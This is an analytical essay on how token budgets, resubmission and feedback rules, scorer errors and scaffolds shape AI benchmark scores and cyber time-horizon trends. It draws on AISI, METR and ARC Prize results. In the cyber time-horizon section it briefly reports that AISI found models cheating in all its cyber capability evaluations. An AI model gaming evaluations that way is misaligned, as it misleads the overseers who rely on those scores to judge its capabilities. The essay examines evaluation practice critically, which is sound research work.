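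The samples are too small for the test to reliably distinguish a slow rise from no rise, though it can show that a curve is steep. On SWE-Bench Pro, each model made about 1,000 runs, so three successes in the last doubling of the token budget count as a plateau and four do not. On FrontierMath, each model made about 120 runs, so a single success in the last doubling adds 0.8 points to the score and gives a slope of 2.8, well above the plateau threshold.

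A more direct check is to count the runs that the budget cut off. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 1,319 school mathematics questions under different output limits. At 256 tokens it scored 51.6%, with 59% of its answers cut short. At 512 it scored 92.0%, and at 1,024 it scored 93.2%, with only 0.2% cut short. Raising the limit further should add at most 0.2 points, because the model always chose its most likely next token and so only the answers that were cut short should change. AISI's test would still classify the score as rising, because the last doubling gives a slope of 3.8.

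Without feedback, AISI's runs used up the budget in 34.5% of cases on TerminalBench, 7.9% on SWE-Bench Pro, 5.8% on FrontierMath, 1.9% on Humanity's Last Exam and none on HealthBench. Nearly all the other runs ended because the model was repeating itself. Under the same rules, a larger budget could change only the runs that used up the original one, so it could raise the average score without feedback by at most 34.5 points on TerminalBench and 5.8 points on FrontierMath.

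These limits depend on the protocol, including its rule for stopping repetitive runs. A scaffold that helped the model stop repeating itself might score higher, and the researchers warn against treating a flat curve as proof that scores on a benchmark can't rise further. A score on a plateau is therefore still only a lower bound, though more tokens used in the same way would not raise it much.

Raising a model's reasoning setting can also fail to improve its score. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a benchmark for organising scattered information into hierarchies, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at a higher reasoning setting. The model used 12% more tokens, and its score changed by −1.0 points, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to +0.7.

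### Reach, reliability and efficiency

The researchers measured three ways in which a newer model can outscore an older one. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, which excludes single lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it typically needs to solve those tasks, so a lower number is better. The table gives the fitted change in each measure from the oldest model to the newest, for tasks of average difficulty.

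| Benchmark | Reach, in points | Reliability, in points | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | No clear change |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | +14.6 | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +20.5 | +19.5 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | No clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | 19% fewer |

Newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens, and this could make their token savings look smaller than they are. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on tasks that every model could solve. The savings on TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench remained, and Humanity's Last Exam still showed no clear change. FrontierMath had only four such problems, too few to test.

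A low token budget mainly hides reach. In a hypothetical example, an old model solves 50 of 100 tasks, using fewer than a million tokens on each. A new model solves the same 50 with the same number of tokens, plus 20 harder tasks that take about 3 million tokens each. With a budget of a million tokens per task, both models score 50%, so there seems to have been no progress. With 10 million, the new model scores 70%. A low budget also hides some reliability, because it ends runs that would have succeeded later. Efficiency gains can still show up at a low budget. A third model that solved the original 50 tasks and the 20 harder ones, using 900,000 tokens on each of the harder ones, would score 70% even with the million-token budget.

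The distinction between efficiency and reach determines whether spending more can make up for using an older model. METR notes that if new models were only cheaper to run for the same result, their curves would shift left by a constant factor, and an older model with a larger budget would catch up. Efficiency would then be an adequate measure of progress. The gains in reach are evidence that new models are not merely cheaper, at least within the budgets that AISI tested.

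AISI's blog post goes further, claiming that newer models gain more from additional compute than older ones do. Outside the cyber tasks, the evidence for this is thin. The study measured the correlation between models' release dates and the steepness of their curves, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on the other two benchmarks. With six models, chance alone would produce 0.60 or more about 7% of the time. MIRI's separate analysis, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that the curves moved upwards over time and the largest useful budget grew, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend. There seems to be better evidence that newer models start from a higher score and keep improving up to larger token budgets.

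AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, which the averages don't show.

### When repeated answers stop giving a lower bound

A run counts as a success in the curves if any of its submissions was correct. Subtracting the gain from resubmission gives roughly what the models would have scored if only their first submissions had counted. The HealthBench figures here are the share of runs that scored above 0.38, the median score across all runs.

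| Benchmark | First submission only | Any submission | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 56% | 63% | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 42% | 9.1 | 25.1 |
| HealthBench | 36% | 50% | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 53% | 67% | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| TerminalBench | 55% | 66% | 8.4 | 12.4 |

On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added about 14 percentage points on average, and tokens beyond the usual budget added 0.3. A published score for a single submission should therefore be compared with the 53% scored without resubmission, not the 67% scored with it. That comparison is still imperfect, because a model that knows it has only one chance might check its work for longer before submitting.

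Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. The models answered about a quarter of the questions correctly on the first attempt. When they could try again, about a third of runs without feedback contained a correct answer, compared with about half of runs with feedback. Successful runs with feedback did not need fewer submissions than those without it, so feedback seems to have helped mainly by keeping the models searching. Of the other benchmarks, only SWE-Bench Pro showed a statistically significant benefit from feedback.

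A 50% score with oracle feedback is a lower bound on what the model can do only for someone who can tell it when it is wrong. A person who asks an expert question because they don't know the answer can't run this protocol, whatever their budget, so it does not count towards their C(m, c). The researchers consider this kind of feedback most realistic where a check already exists, as with running code or verifying a formal proof, and less so for open-ended expert questions. They also excluded the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, since a model with four options and unlimited tries could find the right one by elimination.

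The condition without feedback does not fully solve the problem. The model isn't told which of its answers is right, but it still gets credit if any of them is, whereas a user who receives four different answers has to choose one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that a method can score well when one correct sample is enough but poorly on measures of how reliable each run is.

*InfoOrgBench* shows how much a score can depend on whether the answer key is used to choose among runs. When the same system ran three times on each task, picking the best run with the answer key raised the average score by 4.5 points. Without the key, combining the runs by consensus lowered the average by 0.2 points, and a majority vote raised it by 0.5. Both methods used three times as many tokens as a single run. An older result that METR quotes is more favourable to selection without a key, but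 voting and automatic ranking stopped improving after several hundred samples, while the chance that at least one sample was correct kept growing.

Counting only the last submission would better reflect what a user receives. With oracle feedback, this rule would not change scores on the four benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring, because a run ends at its first correct answer. Without feedback, it could lower scores but not raise them, because a model may replace a right answer with a wrong one. AISI scored its older runs on short cyber tasks by this stricter rule, so those scores do not depend on selecting the best submission.

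Scorer errors could also inflate scores, because each new submission is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. The researchers checked this for Humanity's Last Exam by comparing the language model that marked the answers with two stronger models. The marking model had accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 22 of 184 correct ones, so on balance its errors lowered the scores.

The evidence is less reassuring for HealthBench, where the marks differed from those of the stronger judges with a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. The marks were too high about as often as they were too low, and the researchers argue that these errors cancel out over many submissions. That holds for an average, but the study uses the highest mark in each run, and noise inflates that mark just as it inflates the score of the best of ten scaffolds. Some of HealthBench's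 gain from resubmission may therefore be noise.

### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens to spend on a task can allow one run of 10 million or ten separate runs of 1 million. The researchers compared the two by counting a task as solved if any of the ten short runs solved it. At the caps, splitting the budget raised the average score on every benchmark:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget at which splitting began to help |
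|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5M to 10M |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9M to 10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23M to 30M |

The two largest gains are on the benchmarks where a user would have the most trouble telling which of ten answers is right. The HealthBench gain is also the most sensitive to noise in the marking, because the score now depends on the best mark from ten runs. The smaller gains on the two software benchmarks are more usable because programmers can often test the answers.

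Below the budgets in the last column, the single long run did as well or better. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues offer an explanation based on two other agent evaluations. Successful runs on a given task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so the chance of success stays low up to a certain budget and then rises steeply. If a task takes about 2 million tokens, ten runs of 1 million will nearly all fail, while one run of 10 million will probably succeed. This threshold differs between tasks, so a larger budget passes a few more of them, which also helps explain why benchmark curves look smooth.

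On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less than older ones from splitting the token budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, though 12 problems is a small sample. Always splitting the budget would therefore tend to understate the newest models relative to older ones, and never splitting it would tend to overstate them.

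*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents kept finding better solutions throughout, but the gains eventually shrank. Beyond a certain budget, which varied between benchmarks, continuing a run no longer improved results faster than starting new ones.

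## How the token budget changes the trend in cyber time horizons

If a small token budget lowers the scores of new models more than those of old ones, it makes progress look slower than it is. AISI encountered this problem when estimating the 80% time horizon of leading models on its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses in a target system. Between November 2025 and summer 2026, estimates of the doubling time of this horizon fell from eight months to about six weeks. Newer models did improve faster, but much of the difference comes from a change in the token budget.

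### From eight months to 4.7 months

In November 2025, AISI estimated that both the 50% and the 80% horizon were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. The later estimate implies 5.9-fold growth in a year, compared with 2.8-fold for the earlier one.

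AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reported that two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had much longer time horizons than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether the models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had also nearly reached the limit of what the suite can measure. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. If the six are a random sample of such tasks, solving all of them shows with 95% confidence only that a model can solve at least 61% of such tasks. To show at least 80% with the same confidence, AISI would need a model to solve 14 out of 14 long tasks, and more attempts at the same six would hardly help.

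The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others, and it has few timings for the six longest. If every time were too high by the same proportion, all the horizons would shift together and the doubling time would stay the same, but an error confined to long tasks would change the trend. If the long tasks take experts half as long as AISI thinks, the newest models' horizons would shrink by up to half while the older models' would not change, which could remove one doubling from the trend.

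To check how much the 4.7 months depended on any one model, AISI refitted the trend with each model left out in turn and got results between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It also calculated a similar 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. But leaving out one model cannot reveal an error that affects all of them and grows or shrinks with release date. A token cap can cause such an error. So can cheating, which AISI said in July 2026 it had found in all its cyber capability evaluations. If newer models cheat more often and the scorers miss it, the trend will look too steep.

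### A horizon stated with its conditions

AISI's May post spells out in one sentence what one of its time horizons means, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, as the example. Almost every phrase in that sentence rules out a misreading.

| Phrase | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| "We estimate that" | The figure comes from a fitted curve and could be wrong |
| "in our testing setup" | Another scaffold or set of tools could give another result |
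| "with 2.5M tokens per task" | A larger budget would probably give a longer horizon |
| "Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time" | The threshold is 80%, and a 50% horizon would be longer |
| "at cyber tasks taking human experts 16 minutes" | The time is an expert's, and says nothing about how long the model takes |
| "so long as they are similar to those in our narrow cyber suite" | The claim does not cover attacks on real networks |

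The British government's announcement of AISI's first trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, stated that the length of "some cyber tasks" that AI systems can complete without human direction was roughly doubling every eight months. This statement did not specify how often the systems succeeded or how many tokens they used.

AISI's sentence is a conditional claim about performance under one protocol, written S(m, e) earlier, and does not by itself imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do better. To turn it into a lower bound on capability, an evaluator would replace 16 minutes with the lower end of its error interval and write "with 2.5M tokens or more". The evaluator could also report how many attempts the model made and how many of the human times were estimates.

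A doubling time should be reported with the same conditions as a capability score, along with the period and models used to estimate it. AISI gave both the token budget and the starting point for its estimate of 4.7 months. Its May post gives no starting point for the earlier estimate of eight months, so some of the difference between the two may come from fitting different periods.

### The trend at 50 million tokens

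AISI chose a cap of 2.5 million tokens knowing that it would understate the models' capabilities. It explained in May that without a cap, the models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a time horizon. A fixed cap and a simple scaffold kept horizons measurable and let AISI test every model under the same conditions.

In its post on test-time compute that summer, AISI nevertheless estimated horizons at 50 million tokens. For the best models then available, the 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours at the old cap of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at the higher cap.

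The Decoder reports that cyber time horizons double every 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens and every 40 to 50 days at 50 million. The midpoints, 79 and 45 days, imply that the trend is about 75% steeper at the larger budget, but the ranges are wide enough to include 60%. A trend that is 60% steeper has a doubling time about 38% shorter, not 60% shorter, because the doubling time is divided by 1.6.

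The 60% covers only models from the past year, including GPT-5.5, while the earlier estimate of 4.7 months covers models from late 2024 to February 2026. Dividing 4.7 by 1.6 therefore gives a figure, 2.9 months, that describes no trend AISI measured. At the old cap, the newer models' horizons were already doubling every 79 days, compared with 4.7 months (143 days) in the earlier estimate. That speed-up of about 1.8 times comes entirely from looking at a later period. The larger budget cuts the doubling time from 79 to 45 days, another speed-up of about 1.8 times. Attributing the whole difference between 4.7 months and 45 days to either better models or more tokens overstates that cause's effect by nearly a factor of two.

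The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the 2-hour estimate because it is longer than any task in the suite. AISI obtained it with a penalised fit. An ordinary fit fails when a model passes nearly every task, because the success curve never falls to 80% within the range of the data. Penalising extreme curves always produces a finite estimate, but near the suite's ceiling that estimate depends partly on the penalty's strength.

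AISI describes the success rates behind the 2-hour horizon as "token-censored", which suggests that it let agents run with a large budget and then counted any success after 2.5 million tokens as a failure. METR's objection to capability curves applies here too, because an agent that knew its budget might have had a longer horizon. The 2-hour figure also seems low given that in May GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the cap. A fitted curve can still put the 80% horizon at 2 hours if a model fails enough of the shorter tasks, but the horizons in the two posts should not be joined into one series.

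Lyptus Research found a budget effect of similar size. When it raised the budget for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from 2 million to 10 million tokens, the model's 50% cyber horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus estimated that these horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the increase equals ten months of progress.

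### Why a lower bound on each horizon gives none on the trend

The difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound on the improvement. Likewise, a growth rate fitted to time horizons measured under a token cap is not a lower bound on the true growth rate. A derivation shows what the error in the growth rate depends on.

Let H(t) be the horizon of the best model at time t with a large budget, and K(t) its horizon under the cap. Measure the gap between them in doublings:

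g(t) = log₂ H(t) − log₂ K(t)

A gap of 1 means that the large-budget horizon is twice the capped one, and a gap of 3 means that it is eight times as long. Rearranging and taking the rate of change of each term gives

slope of log₂ K = slope of log₂ H − dg/dt

The slopes are in doublings per month, so the doubling time in months is one divided by the slope. If K is a lower bound on H, the gap g = H − K is never negative, but its rate of change, dg/dt, can be positive, negative or zero.

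Suppose the large-budget horizon rises from 2 to 16 hours over one year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. The capped horizon can grow at the same rate, more slowly or faster, depending on how the gap between the two horizons changes over that year.

| What happens to the gap | Gap at start and end, in doublings | Measured horizon | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays constant | 2 and 2 | 30 minutes to 4 hours | 4 months |
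| It widens, because newer models gain more from extra tokens | 1 and 2 | 1 hour to 4 hours | 6 months |
| It narrows, because the evaluator's effort grows | 3 and 1 | 15 minutes to 8 hours | 2.4 months |

Every measured horizon in the table is a valid lower bound. Only the constant gap gives the right trend, even though it makes each horizon too short by a factor of four. In the last row, K no longer results from a fixed cap. The evaluator might have bought more tokens as prices fell, or spent more time adapting the scaffold to the newest model, in which case the measured trend includes the evaluator's improvement.

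A reader could easily make this last error with AISI's published figures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at 2.5 million tokens, and the later frontier horizon was 14 hours at 50 million, an increase of 5.7 doublings. With the budget held at 2.5 million tokens, the horizon rises only to about 2 hours, or 2.9 doublings. Nearly half of the apparent progress would therefore come from the larger budget.

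AISI's comparison at two fixed budgets shows a widening gap between time horizons. If the large-budget slope is 1.6 times the capped slope, the gap grows at 0.6 times the capped slope. The capped horizon doubles every 79 days, or 4.6 times a year, so the gap grows by about 2.8 doublings a year. The present gap, from 2 hours to 14 hours, is also 2.8 doublings. Taken literally, the fits imply that a year earlier a budget 20 times as large would have added almost nothing.

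*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular in March 2026, gives some support for this. It says that extra budget had rarely changed results until recently. But it also found that older models gained substantially from larger budgets, though less than newer ones, so the gap was probably never zero and the fit may exaggerate how fast it grew. AISI's two examples also suggest this. From the recent model to the frontier, the capped horizon tripled, from 40 minutes to 2 hours, and the large-budget horizon grew 3.5-fold, from 4 to 14 hours, which is only 14% more doublings. These figures are too heavily rounded to be conclusive, but the 60% seems to depend a good deal on the older models in the fit.

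Whatever its exact size, the widening cannot have gone on at this rate for much more than a year, because the gap cannot be negative. This is another reason not to extend the 60% back to late 2024. The trend at 50 million tokens may not be the true one either, because AISI found still higher scores for the latest models at 100 million tokens or more. The same derivation applies to the gap between those two budgets.

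### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

A cap can affect new models more because longer tasks tend to need more tokens. AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens that any observed agent had needed to solve a task, for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. Both sets roughly followed a power law:

tokens needed = a × (human time)^α

Here a is a constant, and AISI put α at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if α is 1, and about five times as many if α is 0.7.

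A token cap can flatten the trend by limiting new models more than old ones. If the cap is enough for most tasks of up to 2 hours, an old model that can only manage 20-minute tasks is limited by its ability, so extra tokens would hardly help it. A new model that could manage 14-hour tasks would run out of tokens on many of them. The old model's horizon would stay at 20 minutes, but the new one's would be held to around 2 hours. One of the six long tasks shows this effect, as GPT-5.5 did not solve it reliably under a token cap but solved it on every attempt without one.

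New models could avoid this if they needed far fewer tokens for the same work. But efficiency contributed less than reach and reliability to the gains reported in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). MIRI also found that models trained with more compute gain more per token on harder, longer tasks.

The power law overpredicts how much a larger budget lengthens the horizon. If tokens were the only limit, a budget 20 times as large would lengthen the horizon 20-fold when α = 1, and about 70-fold when α = 0.7. AISI's frontier horizon grew sevenfold. In the Lyptus result, five times the budget gave 3.4 times the horizon, compared with the 5 to 10 times that the power law would predict. Many failures under a cap must therefore have causes that a larger budget does not fix.

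Task length is also only loosely related to the number of tokens needed. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens, so a long task does not always need a large budget. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that experts' difficulty ratings for 500 programming tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark only weakly predicted how many tokens an agent used, with easy and hard tasks overlapping across the whole range. This is compatible with AISI's finding, because only three of the 500 tasks were rated at more than four hours, and a trend that is visible between one-minute and ten-hour tasks can disappear among tasks that mostly take less than an hour. The SWE-bench study also counted all the tokens that agents used, including wasted ones, while AISI counted only the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens.

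AISI's exponent may be too low. The data can include only tasks that some agent solved, so it omits long tasks that need more tokens than any agent received. AISI's illustration suggests a steeper relationship, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. With α = 1, if a one-minute task needs 5,000 tokens, an hour-long task would need 60 times as many, or 300,000, which is well short of millions. The illustration is at best a rough guide to setting a budget.

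### What a fixed cap keeps constant

The best argument for a fixed token cap is that it rules out budget changes as a cause of changes in the results. If AISI had given each new model as many tokens as it could use, it would have risked the narrowing gap shown in the last row of the table. A low cap also makes the tasks harder for models that would otherwise pass nearly all of them, so models take longer to reach the suite's ceiling.

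A token cap keeps the test protocol constant, but an accurate trend needs the gap between measured and actual capability to stay constant too. That happens only if all models gain equally from extra tokens, which AISI's later work suggests they do not. The 4.7-month estimate is therefore a good measure of how fast models improve when they have 2.5 million tokens per task, but a doubtful one of how fast capability is growing for someone with a larger budget.

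For security decisions, the second question usually matters more, and a larger budget is not very expensive. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs in the March study cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The main expense comes from the number of tasks and repeated runs. Models first solved about 8% of the tasks between 10 million and 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a danger threshold. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size costs about twice as much as the last.

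Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at very small budgets, because almost no attempts succeed, and rises again at very large ones, because agents keep spending on runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is efficient for testing, but a model may be able to do more with a larger budget, and an attacker determined to break into a particular network might pay for one.

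Under the same token cap, spending can differ widely between models. *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, published by The Decoder, reports that a run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's larger tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the openly released GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, a user could buy about 7 billion tokens from DeepSeek. If capability means the best performance at a given cost, as in C(m, c), a comparison at equal tokens favours the expensive models. Token prices also fall over time, so a fixed token cap represents a shrinking budget in dollars.

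Testing every model in the series at two or more fixed budgets combines most of the advantages. Each trend then has a constant protocol, and the difference between the trends shows how fast the gap between results at different budgets is changing. AISI's summer analysis did this for the past year's models, and AISI says it now tests frontier models at several budgets.

### Larger tests on simulated networks

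AISI also runs agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a complete attack takes many steps. It has too few ranges to calculate time horizons from them, but the runs use far larger token budgets. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges: The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

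The models also improved at a fixed budget. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best run at any budget reached step 22 of 32. A few months later, Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps. No model that AISI had tested by that summer could do so with less than 30 million tokens, so none would have finished under the 2.5 million cap.

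Small changes in the model or the human time estimate can move such results. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, an early version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a later one in 6 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. The later version also completed the industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI's paper gave a human time of 14 hours for The Last Ones, but its later posts give about 20. That revision equals half a doubling, or more than two months of progress at a doubling time of 4.7 months.

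In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At least half of its runs would therefore have failed under a cap of 50 million tokens, the budget AISI had used for its steeper trend months earlier. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, presumably for the fastest run.

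AISI said that the results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". Larger budgets, better scaffolds or human guidance could improve on them. But nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router unintentionally let the agents reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The results are a floor for the range as AISI built it, but the models' success rate could be lower if the router were configured as intended.

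## The same model in different scaffolds

METR normally runs models in its own general-purpose scaffolds, but programmers mostly use commercial ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which the companies have tuned to their own models. A common objection is that METR's time horizons therefore understate what models can do. A forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, claims that much of the practical improvement in AI programming between April and December 2025 came from these commercial scaffolds and not from better models. METR tested the objection on two models and found no clear difference, but on other benchmarks a change of scaffold has moved a single model's score by more than 30 points.

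### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

In February 2026 METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on its time-horizon tasks and compared the results with earlier ones from its own scaffolds. The earlier Opus 4.5 runs used ReAct, a plain loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. The earlier GPT-5 runs used Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals so that the scaffold can carry out the best one.

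Codex is also a simple loop, but it has a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can start extra agents to search code or plan the next steps. Both give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

METR compared the scaffolds with a bootstrap, which draws many samples at random from the original results, with repeats, and recalculates the time horizons for each. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 the longer horizon in 50.7% of the samples. Codex gave GPT-5 the longer horizon in 14.5%, so Triframe was ahead in the other 85.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, because by the usual standard one scaffold would have to be ahead in about 97.5% of the samples.

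These percentages show how often a scaffold wins, not by how much. The horizons are uncertain, so either scaffold could have a moderate but real advantage. METR concludes only that the choice of scaffold doesn't make "a huge difference" for these two models. Its earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max hadn't shown major improvements either.

METR's checks for technical faults favoured the commercial scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. METR looked for tasks on which they did much worse than its own scaffolds, read those runs, and rescored correct answers that the scorer had rejected over stray spaces or line breaks. This could only help Claude Code and Codex, but they still did not outperform METR's scaffolds. METR's scaffolds had a different advantage. Preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does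 better in Triframe, and METR ran each model in whichever of the two seems to suit it better.

The token budget was 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5 in every scaffold. AISI's study of larger budgets suggests that these limits could have lowered the scores of a scaffold that needs more tokens. METR plotted capability curves to check. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly reached a plateau, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.

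METR also notes that a related model, GPT-5-Codex, might use the Codex scaffold much better than GPT-5 does, but doubts that this would more than double the horizon. A doubling would still be sizeable, equal to several months of progress on METR's trend. METR describes its adaptations of the two products as rough, and thinks that telling the agents not to give up early might improve their results moderately.

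Some of the failed runs suggest why a product designed for use with people might lose its advantage in an automated test. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a short report offering further help, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once identified its solution as poor at the last step of a four-step plan, but submitted it anyway. On a task that allowed only a few queries, it used most of them on a script that did not print the results. A human user would often have caught such mistakes. METR's horizons measure only what an agent does without human help, so the forum post may still be right that the new scaffolds made programmers more productive.

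### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A much larger scaffold effect appeared on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. This benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation consists of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The model has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan a solution. People can solve all of the games. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, which for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, drawn from about 500 members of the public. A score of 62.7% therefore does not mean that the model solved 62.7% of the games.

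In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation reports results in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The games were semi-private, meaning that the foundation does not publish them but has to send them to the model's provider during a test.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
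|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Standard harness gives the model all the information it needs to solve the game, but the model must decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness adds two features of OpenAI's service. One preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. The other, compaction, condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

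OpenAI had drawn attention to these features in late July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With both features switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

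ARC Prize did not test the two features separately on Astra, but the bottom row of its table shows the score rising from 35.2% to 96.7% at the "none" setting. If that setting really switches off private reasoning, the harness has no reasoning to preserve, and the rise would have to come from the way it handles the conversation history.

The headline comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% also changes the reasoning setting, from max to high. With max reasoning in both harnesses, the score rises from 62.7% to 98.6%. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores mean little. The higher-scoring run also cost less, so a smaller budget can't explain the lower score. Both scores are lower bounds on what Astra can do for about $26,000, but 62.7% is a very loose one.

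ARC Prize nevertheless treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, because the Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under these conditions. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any human skill as efficiently as people do.

When it launched the benchmark, ARC Prize said it also excluded custom scaffolds because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build a system for a particular task. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is a good argument against scaffolds that contain a strategy for the game, but a weak one against the Provider Adapter harness,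 whose memory features are useful for any long task and with which Astra scored 99.9% on unpublished games.

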